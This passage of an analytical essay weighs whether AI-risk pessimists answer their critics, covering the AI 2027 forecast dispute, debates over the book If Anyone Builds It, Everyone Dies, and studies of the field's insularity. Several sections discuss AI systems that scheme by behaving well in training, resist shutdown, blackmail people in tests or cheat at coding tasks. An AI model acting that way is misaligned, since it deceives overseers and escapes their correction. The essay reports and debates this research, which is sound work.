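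This doesn't prove that the arguments have no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. The result is some evidence against the view that critics would change their minds after reading a page or two, but it leaves open whether they would after studying the subject for a month.

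Some of the respondents who disliked their passage explained why. One made a specific objection to its extrapolation from a graph, saying that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than physics allows. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is closer to a dismissal.

### What researchers say when someone explains the argument

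Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitations didn't mention AI safety, so people were unlikely to have volunteered because they already cared about it. But usually fewer than one in twenty accepted, and Gates thought the low acceptance rate favoured friendly people who liked talking about their work or wanted the payment.

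About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Gates then explained two arguments to them, so anyone who objected afterwards had heard the arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive whose owners want it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

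Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the hour-long conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Those who had already heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument, and 30 people accepted it without having heard of alignment.

The most common objections to the first argument were that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that they would catch faults in testing, and that nobody would design an objective with such consequences. Some said that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems of their own. People mostly answered the second argument by saying that a sensible designer would avoid creating the incentive, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had given Russell much the same answers in 2019. The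 22 per cent who thought advanced AI would never arrive rejected premise 1 instead, usually because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it.

Hanson expects outsiders to ask only whether the whole idea is plausible, but most of these researchers were outsiders, and many of them named the step they doubted. However, Gates had asked about each step separately, which invites an answer about that step. If a stranger had asked them whether AI would kill everyone, many might have said that it sounded like science fiction. The counts are also rough, because one person sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed frustrated.

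Five or six months later, 51 per cent said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people may be generous to an interviewer they liked. Still, Field's five-minute passages did not have similar success.

### Why some researchers leave the subject alone

Critics may also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the argument. One researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory wrote in 2022 that just raising the dangers of advanced AI over lunch was a faux pas. It distracted people from their work, it was rude because it implied that the work might be harmful, and it was low-status because colleagues associated the topic with LessWrong and with politics they disliked. This is one person's recollection, and the stigma may have faded since, but better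 arguments wouldn't remove that kind of stigma.

Gates heard milder versions. Many researchers assumed that the companies or the government were already handling the problem. Others had different priorities, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems before working on it.

*How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, a 2023 post on LessWrong (the "LW" of the title), quotes a harsher explanation from 1a3orn. In 1a3orn's view, the alignment field seen from a distance has long-standing disagreements about basic matters and many theories, few of which have produced concrete predictions that differ from what everyone else expects. The field will also carry on even if someone criticises one part of it well. 1a3orn thinks that an engineer who sees all this can reasonably decline to engage, and that these features are evidence of something wrong with the field's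 thinking.

The last point is the most practical. An engineer who spends a month refuting one argument gets little for the effort if everyone then moves on to another. The other two points are weaker evidence against the field than they may seem, because people who study machines that don't yet exist would probably disagree about basics and have few tested theories even if the danger were real. The reply as a whole is general, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as Alexander's decision to trust the professors about Velikovsky.

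### Critics who name a premise

Some critics have answered the argument in great detail. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces it to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future.

On goals, Grace distinguishes a system that always does whatever scores highest on a fixed scale from one that merely tends to bring something about. The first kind has a use for nearly every resource in the universe. The second might be a robot that tidies a house by following many if–then rules and never looks for strange new ways to do it. Businesses want AI that can work towards an objective without nasty surprises, so Grace expects them to buy something between the two. Such a system might plan cleverly for Walmart's profits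 and never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't the sort of thing it learned to do.

She also questions whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a future designed without any regard for boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible. A philosopher trying to write down everything people value might leave something out, as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs includes it.

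I think that is a good answer to the worry about leaving something out, but a pessimist has a reply.

An image generator only has to produce typical faces, but a powerful agent searches for whatever scores highest, and small errors in what it has learned do the most damage in those cases. Grace also accepts that her argument fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share our values. She doesn't claim to have refuted the case for AI risk, and says she wrote the list before reading other people's arguments. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers her point by point.

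Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* attacks the inference that training will probably produce a scheming AI system because there are so many more ways to scheme than to be honestly well behaved. A scheming system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Carlsmith had discussed the argument, which holds that almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few goals would make it honestly well behaved.

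Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs, and is then given 20 new ones. There are 1,048,576 ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. Somebody who only counted the possibilities would expect the network to do no better than chance, but real networks label most new photographs correctly, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a 2026 list of such criticisms, Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that working proteins can't have evolved because so many more proteins don't work.

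This defeats the simple version of the argument, but it doesn't show that training favours honesty. Engineers can check whether a system has labelled a photograph correctly, but they can't tell a schemer from an honest system by checking its answers, because both would give the same ones for as long as anyone was checking. Pessimists need some other reason to expect schemers, and critics also need a reason if they expect honest systems.

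The philosopher David Thorstad disputes premise 3 in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI systems will quickly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad thinks it needs very strong evidence, because it assumes that growth will keep accelerating for a long time. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law for decades, but by 2014 doing so took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Self-improving AI would have to get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. He also examines the arguments that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers gave for the hypothesis, and concludes that they mostly assume the growth they need to establish.

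Thorstad's objection is serious for foom but less so for Carlsmith's version. Gyges adds that modern AI needs so much electricity and computing power that no system could outgrow the world from somebody's basement, and says that much more efficient computers or algorithms would weaken this argument. This is useful because the other side then knows what evidence would matter.

Prominent critics are often much briefer. In June 2023 the BBC reported that LeCun had called fears of AI threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He had given Russell five replies online four years earlier, but anyone who knew only the BBC quote would think he had no argument. A news report may include only a speaker's dismissal because it has little room for the reasons behind it.

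The critics who name a premise they dispute are not typical outsiders, because they learned the argument from people who believed it. Grace founded AI Impacts, Belrose and Pope had both worked on alignment, and Thorstad had been at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose researchers took existential risk very seriously. Hanson could say that real outsiders still reply only in general terms. But if anyone who studies the details no longer counts as an outsider, careful criticism could never prove him wrong.

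### The book that was supposed to settle what the argument is

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, published a long reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They said they wanted to engage with their critics but found no standard argument to answer, so they chose the book as the nearest thing to one.

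Carlsmith had set out numbered premises four years earlier, so critics who wanted a tidy argument could have responded to his. Choosing Yudkowsky's book was still reasonable, because far more people will encounter the argument through Yudkowsky than through Carlsmith, but the critics had to extract the premises themselves. They complain that the chapter on why AI goes wrong contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but practically no research on real AI systems. One of the book's three parts consists entirely of a story about an AI called Sable.

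According to Barnett and colleagues, the book's central claim is that present training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants and produced humans who like ice cream. They expect results that are just as hard to predict from gradient descent, the method engineers use to repeatedly adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

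Barnett and his co-authors reply specifically that people mostly do get what they train for. They argue that evolution can only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like learning than like evolution. In human learning, for example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

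Christiano, who takes the danger of AI much more seriously than they do, had made a related objection in 2022. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected that carefully breeding humans for friendliness and obedience would work across the present range of human ability, though it might fail at some level far beyond that. His conclusion is more cautious than the book's or its critics', and it leaves open what happens with superintelligence, the case they are arguing about.

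The Mechanize founders also deny that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can defeat us, when people can test their ideas, and a time after, when the ideas must already work. The founders reply that AI will spend a long time in between. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and argue that people could watch and correct systems of roughly that strength. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found faults and fixed them. A pessimist can accept all this and still doubt that lessons from systems too weak to defeat us will hold for the first one strong enough to do it.

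### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues think the book's deeper fault is its method, which they call "more theology than science". Millions of people use AI every day, and as of November 2025 they had rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train AI systems to look friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without some evidence of a plot.

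The comparison leaves out why we trust the colleague. We have known thousands of people, hardly any of them poisoners, and nobody trained this one to bring cookies. Suppose a well-meaning AI system would act friendly in 99 per cent of tests and a scheming one in 98 per cent. Friendly behaviour in one test then multiplies the odds that the system means well by only about 1.01. But it gives us no reason to suspect a plot either, so the pessimists need independent evidence that training produces bad goals.

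The book's online appendix offers some evidence, including AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks, or praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-authors reply that this is recognisably human behaviour, so it counts against the theory that AI has alien drives. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the word "alien" was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That answer defends the book's conclusion but gives up the part of its argument that depends on AI drives being alien.

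The LessWrong user S.K. went through the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. They called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk and restated the chapters as plain claims, which suggests that the premises weren't so hard to find. S.K. also pointed to a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals, an obsession that is harder to call human than antisemitism is. As for the absence of takeover plots, no existing system could survive without people, so one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying yet.

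That is a fair explanation, but it makes today's calm compatible with the theory whether or not the theory is true. S.K.'s answer about learning from mistakes is weaker. It relies on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which a fictional company improves its AI step by step and notices the danger very late. The story shows how gradual correction could fail, but critics who have just complained about parables are unlikely to accept it as evidence that correction will fail.

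Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the demand for evidence was a mistake. The reader argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that if a danger follows logically from what such systems would be like, "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't refute it. The logic is right, but the conclusion still depends on whether the premises are true. One premise is that gradient descent produces goals its users can't predict, and researchers can investigate that now by studying how real networks learn. Barnett and his co-authors wanted a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, and said explicitly that they weren't asking to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

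### Putting numbers on the book's case

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also reviewed the book in 2025, and estimated the probability of each step towards extinction. He gave a 90 per cent chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training would leave them badly misaligned, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods would then fail to fix the problem. He gave a 40 per cent chance that no near-disaster would frighten humanity into stopping in time, and an 80 per cent chance that a misaligned AI could actually kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give about a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction.

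Pessimists distrust multiplying probabilities this way, as Shapira did when Hanson did it. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than it looked, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that better methods fail from 30 to 60 per cent, and the chance of no timely warning from 40 to 70 per cent, brings the total to about 9 per cent.

The quarrel about evolution is only part of the disagreement. Suppose a reader fully accepts the book's account of training and raises the chance that ordinary training goes wrong from 30 per cent to 100. If she keeps the reviewer's other figures, her overall estimate is still below 9 per cent. To come close to the claim in the book's title, she must also believe that nobody will find a better method and that no early failure will give enough warning.

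## Are the pessimists a closed group that ignores its careful critics?

Many critics do name the premise they reject, so Hanson's account is only partly right about outsiders. He also told Hanania that insiders care far more about a famous person's passing remark than about careful work by somebody obscure, and he describes such groups as mostly inviting and listening to their own members. Pessimists do much of their arguing in public, so readers can check whom they answer and work with.

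### Who gets an answer

Yann LeCun and Tyler Cowen are among the most famous critics of the pessimists. Russell answered LeCun in the same online thread in 2019. In March 2023 Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee what a change as large as advanced AI will bring, and that people should go ahead with it anyway. Three days later Scott Alexander argued in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine.

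Katja Grace is much less famous, but Jenner and Treutlein answered her list of objections within the month. Quintin Pope waited longer after arguing, in April 2023, that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control. Readers discussed his essay in the comments, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, did not publish his long rebuttal until October. He said he was responding because the essay had just won a prize.

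The last of these critics is a physicist who writes as titotal and who attacked a well-known AI forecast in 2025.

| Critic | Who answered | How soon | What the reply did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2019 | Russell | In the same thread | Gave a toy model, then took up some of LeCun's points |
| Cowen, March 2023 | Alexander | Three days | Attacked one inference |
| Grace, October 2022 | Jenner and Treutlein | The same month | Went through her objections point by point |
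| Pope, April 2023 | Mowshowitz | About six months | Went through the essay at length |
| titotal, June 2025 | AI Futures Project | A comment first, a full article later | Conceded errors, paid him and corrected the forecast |

Five cases can illustrate Hanson's claim but can't prove or refute it. If nobody answered a critic, there is no reply to find, so a table like this will always make the group look responsive.

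The careful critics in these cases got thorough answers, while the famous ones got quick answers, which isn't the neglect Hanson describes. Pope's case comes closest to it, because his argument was just as good in April as in October. The difference was that a large funder had since given it a prize.

All three careful critics also published where pessimists were likely to see their work. Grace and Pope came from the pessimists' own circles, and titotal posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The response to an economist who raised the same objections in an economics journal would be a harder test of whether pessimists listen to outsiders.

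### A physicist checks the code of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the story about a fictional AI company, in April 2025 with five technical appendices. The group reported that almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. One appendix forecast when a real company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

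In June, titotal (2025) criticized that appendix in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He admitted that he had been happy to dismiss the forecast and wait for it to fail, until it kept spreading. So critics, too, can respond to a work because it is famous.

The simpler of the appendix's two methods extends METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It starts in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The time horizon first doubles in four and a half months. In one version of the forecast, every later doubling takes equally long. In another, called superexponential, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

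Eli Lifland, one of the authors, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. If a working year has 2,000 hours, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. They would take about six years if each took the same time, but only about three if each took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The superexponential curve was titotal's main target. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6), so the total never exceeds 45 months. The doublings in Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips also have a finite total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. As titotal pointed out, an AI system that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

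The curve could still be a good approximation for a few years, but the data couldn't show that it was. METR's graph had eleven data points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

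He found several other faults:

- The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that research was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the speed-up at 3 to 30 per cent.
- The authors had shared a graph that other people took for the model's prediction, but it hadn't come from the model.
- The second method, which the authors preferred, seemed to start from a curve fitted to AI scores on a set of research tasks. The code ignored that curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

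At first titotal called the last of these a falsehood. He apologised after finding that the authors had listed the chosen dates in a table he had overlooked, but he still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo first replied in a comment, where they thanked titotal, accepted several of his corrections and gave him $500, but said that his criticisms wouldn't significantly move their median date. They later edited the comment to concede that the criticisms might.

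AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the problem with running the model backwards came largely from a bug, and that fixing it delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. The group also corrected mistakes found by another critic, Peter Johnson, who received $500 as well, and made a few smaller fixes of its own. Together, the changes moved the simpler method's median date, with Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

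They kept the superexponential curve and decided that they should have given it more weight than the original 45 per cent. They argued that an AI system able to do everything people can do, however long the task takes them, has an infinite time horizon by definition. It can reach that horizon with a finite amount of computing power only if later doublings are easier than earlier ones. But titotal thought an infinite time horizon made no sense, because it would mean completing a task that takes a person forever.

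AI Futures Project noticed that people arguing about infinite time horizons were talking past one another. Some took a time horizon to measure how long a task takes a person, and others how hard the task is in itself, for instance how many steps it has. An infinite time horizon in the first sense means only that no human task is too long for the AI system, but in the second sense it means that no task at all is too hard, which is much less believable. This distinction clears up the dispute about infinity, but it doesn't justify the 10 per cent figure, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had conceded in their comment that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

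The two sides also disagreed about whether to use a poor model to make decisions. As a physicist, titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to match existing data before anyone made decisions with it. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid such decisions. Someone considering law school can estimate the chance that AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off, or ignore the question and in effect assume it won't.

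Lifland is right about the student, who needs some estimate, even a rough one. But titotal also worried about readers who see graphs and code and mistake a rough estimate for rigorous research. Some pessimists shared that worry. One LessWrong reader complained that the authors seemed to have tuned the model's details to support their intuitions. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the criticism, but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and could have left "bad" out of his title.

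This exchange counts against Hanson's picture of a group that stops engaging with critics once it has money and recognition. An unpaid critic with no standing in AI research got a detailed answer and changed a prominent forecast. But the forecasters had offered bounties for mistakes before he wrote, and his criticism was about when powerful AI will arrive. A pessimist can move a date by two years and still believe that AI will be dangerous, so admitting a bug in a timeline is much easier than admitting that training usually produces the goals people want.

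### Prizes for disagreeing

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith wrote his report, has paid people to challenge its more basic beliefs. In March 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays that might change the organization's views on when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 entries. That September, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winning entries, which shared $225,000.

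| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What various reference classes imply about AI catastrophe |
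| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step affects the overall risk |

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated existential risks. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

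Several of the winners gave the pessimists reasons to worry less, some without discussing the mechanics of AI. Halperin and his co-authors argued from interest rates. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. If investors took AGI seriously, long-term interest rates would be high, and they weren't. This argument won a first prize, even though it takes the kind of outside view that insiders supposedly have no patience with.

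The judges sometimes gave an essay a prize because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. This is a sensible way to run such a contest, but it means a prize is evidence that the funder read the criticism, not that it changed its mind or spent its money differently.

The prizes do only a little to address Sempere's worry that the community pays people to look for reasons to fear AI and not for reasons against. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The $300,000 in prizes is about 0.15 per cent of that. Much of the larger sum supports research that could just as well turn out to be reassuring, so the ratio doesn't measure bias. Still, a young researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated can enter a contest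 but doesn't have the same chance of a salary as one who thinks it is real.

### Forums, friends and funders

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues take a less favorable view of prize competitions in their 2024 study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), to existential risk and to the long-term future now form a single "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another, and they both produce the field's claims and recruit the people who will believe them.

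Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and moves on to online forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. This student may never meet a well-informed sceptic. The Worldviews Contest both put Pope's objections in front of a large funder and gave the people who wrote its 135 entries a reason to work on the questions that the funder cared about.

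The study describes one community in detail and deliberately doesn't examine others, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Medical students, for example, also read set books, join societies and take advice from the people who will later hire them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compare researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics here means research on harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 about either field. They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

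They found that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5 per cent for links involving safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for links involving ethics researchers. If the two groups were equally large and people chose co-authors regardless of side, about half the links would do so. Just 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups.

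I think the figure of 83.1 per cent overstates the divide.

Roytburg and Miller used two lists of keywords, one for each side, to label authors by the terms in their papers. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards the safety label for both, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if nobody cared about sides. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the network at random, but neither test removes this effect. Their data also show less division than the headline result suggests, since 51 per cent of people with at least two papers had used terms from both lists.

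The study also doesn't measure pessimists directly, because someone who makes image recognition more reliable may count as a safety researcher without expecting any catastrophe. Judged by co-authorship, ethics researchers are nearly as closed as safety researchers, so anyone who takes the result as evidence that safety researchers refuse to listen would have to conclude much the same about ethics researchers.

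Pessimists and their critics accuse each other of not listening. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collect these complaints but warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Ethics researchers call the people worried about extinction a cloistered group from a few elite universities who give probabilities without evidence. Those people reply that their critics insult them instead of arguing, by calling the fear of AI a fetish and language models "spicy autocorrect". Bristow and colleagues think the two communities have often had little real contact and so talk past each other. Neither community matches the general public in Hanson's account, since both consist of specialists with their own conferences and vocabulary.

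Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a more personal insularity among safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, many of whom live with, work with and date one another. Paul Christiano founded the research centre from which METR grew, later headed safety at a US government AI institute, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Sources told Transformer that people generally handle such ties in good faith. But a researcher who calls a whole line of work worthless may be criticising a housemate's job and a friend's grants.

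Alignment researchers' publishing habits make it harder for outsiders to check their work. They often post their findings on LessWrong, or put papers online before peer review, because conferences take months. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

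Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods. Other researchers warn that studies of scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when psychologists believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Later analysis of film of a chimpanzee called Nim suggested that he had mostly been copying his teachers' signs to get rewards. The people who decided what counted as language had hoped to see it, though nobody had lied. A small group of researchers who expect AI to scheme could misread its behaviour in the same way.

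But people in fast-moving specialist fields usually cluster, as Transformer itself acknowledges. They work with others who know the subject, and a young field has few of them. Several readers who replied to the article praised it, but one thought that most of its criticism was a few years out of date. This reader pointed out that training programmes now advertise for people outside the old circles, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another reader said that most graduates of the MATS training programme publish at mainstream conferences, and that the *AI 2027* authors had worked closely with the people behind *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did.

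A group can be socially close and still answer its critics. The *AI 2027* authors belong to the circles that Transformer describes, yet they paid a stranger for finding their mistakes. The more serious risk is that nobody outside the group looks closely enough to find them. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027*, though some saw only parts of it, and the bug was still there when it was published.

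Some of the closure was deliberate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that many people in the field avoided publicity because they feared that talk of superintelligence would start a race to build it. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's book helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Their motive is more respectable than vanity, but either way outsiders can't assess arguments made in private. When interviewers asked 17 prominent safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes, the main complaints included too much theoretical argument and "being too insular".

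### Is it still a small group?

Hanson's account is about a small group, but the pessimists are no longer a very small group, at least among AI researchers. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Carlsmith's estimate had been a little above 10 per cent, so many researchers were about as worried as he was. But only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Most respondents also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

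The group looks much smaller if only campaigners are counted. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Many Americans dislike AI, but mostly for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs or being spied on. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

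Open letters are a poor way to count pessimists. More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so a person who worried only about propaganda could sign it. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is closer to the pessimists' view, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could agree with it.

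Even an accurate count of pessimists would be weak evidence that they are right unless they had judged the matter independently. Suppose an outsider thinks a competent person has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a sound argument and a 30 per cent chance of accepting an unsound one. One such person's agreement doubles the odds that the conclusion is true. If ten people each examined a separate piece of evidence, their agreement would multiply the odds by about a thousand, raising the probability of a claim from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If nine of them had only taken the first person's word for it, the odds would double, raising the probability to about 2 per cent.

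The real pessimists are somewhere between these extremes. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them into the field. A small circle of donors pays for much of the training that newcomers receive. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. A thousand more students who have read the same books can do a lot more research, but their agreement adds little evidence that the pessimists are right.

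Some of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment but accepted the argument about unintended goals. They can't have been following the community's opinion, though they were all responding to the same argument from the same interviewer. Pessimists can also now point to experiments in which AI systems cheated at tasks or blackmailed people, so a newcomer in 2026 can have reasons for worry that nobody had in 2008. If someone who spent decades building AI became worried after studying such results, that gives an outsider better evidence than the worry of someone who was worried from the start.

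## Does longer discussion bring the two sides closer?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had people argue about AI for months, and their views barely changed. If pessimists and critics mostly talk past each other, a long and patient conversation between people who have done the reading ought to help. In theory it should even end the disagreement, because a mathematician proved in the 1970s that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing.

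### Why perfectly rational people would agree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people who have the same prior and revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule must end up with equal probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge, even if they learned different things. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

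To see how agreement comes about, suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 9 at random and gets 1. Ann can tell only whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped, and they take turns announcing the probability that the number is 3 or 4.

1. Ann knows the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 if it were 4, 5 or 6, but she would have said 0 for anything higher. Bob now knows that she has ruled out 7, 8 and 9.
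2. Bob knows the number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2. He would have said 0 if it were 5 or 6, so both now know it is 4 or less.
3. Ann says 1/3 again. If the number were 4, she would have worked that out from Bob's answer and said 1. So Bob can rule out 4.
4. Bob now knows it is 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3.

Ann and Bob never tell each other what they saw. Ann gives the same figure twice, and Bob changes his mind the second time because she has kept to it after hearing his. They end up agreeing on a one-in-three chance for something false, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

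In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson asked why real people don't behave like this. Cowen is the economist who later made the modest forecast about AI and American growth. They thank Yudkowsky for his comments on the paper. He and Hanson debated foom four years later, so both probably knew the theory when they failed to agree.

Cowen and Hanson argue that results similar to the theorem's hold under much weaker conditions than ideal reasoning. People can be slightly unsure that they heard each other correctly, or that the other person is sincere. They can also have many biases, provided that some rational part of the mind corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive might correct for the reports of foolish employees.

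*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson 2002) shows that if two people have common priors, neither can publicly predict which way the other will disagree with them next. People in real arguments can easily make such predictions, so they fall short of the standard. If John says a car is six years old and Mary then says three, she can be fairly sure that his next estimate will be above three. Shapira could have told his audience before the debate that Hanson's p(doom) would stay far below his own.

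### Different starting points

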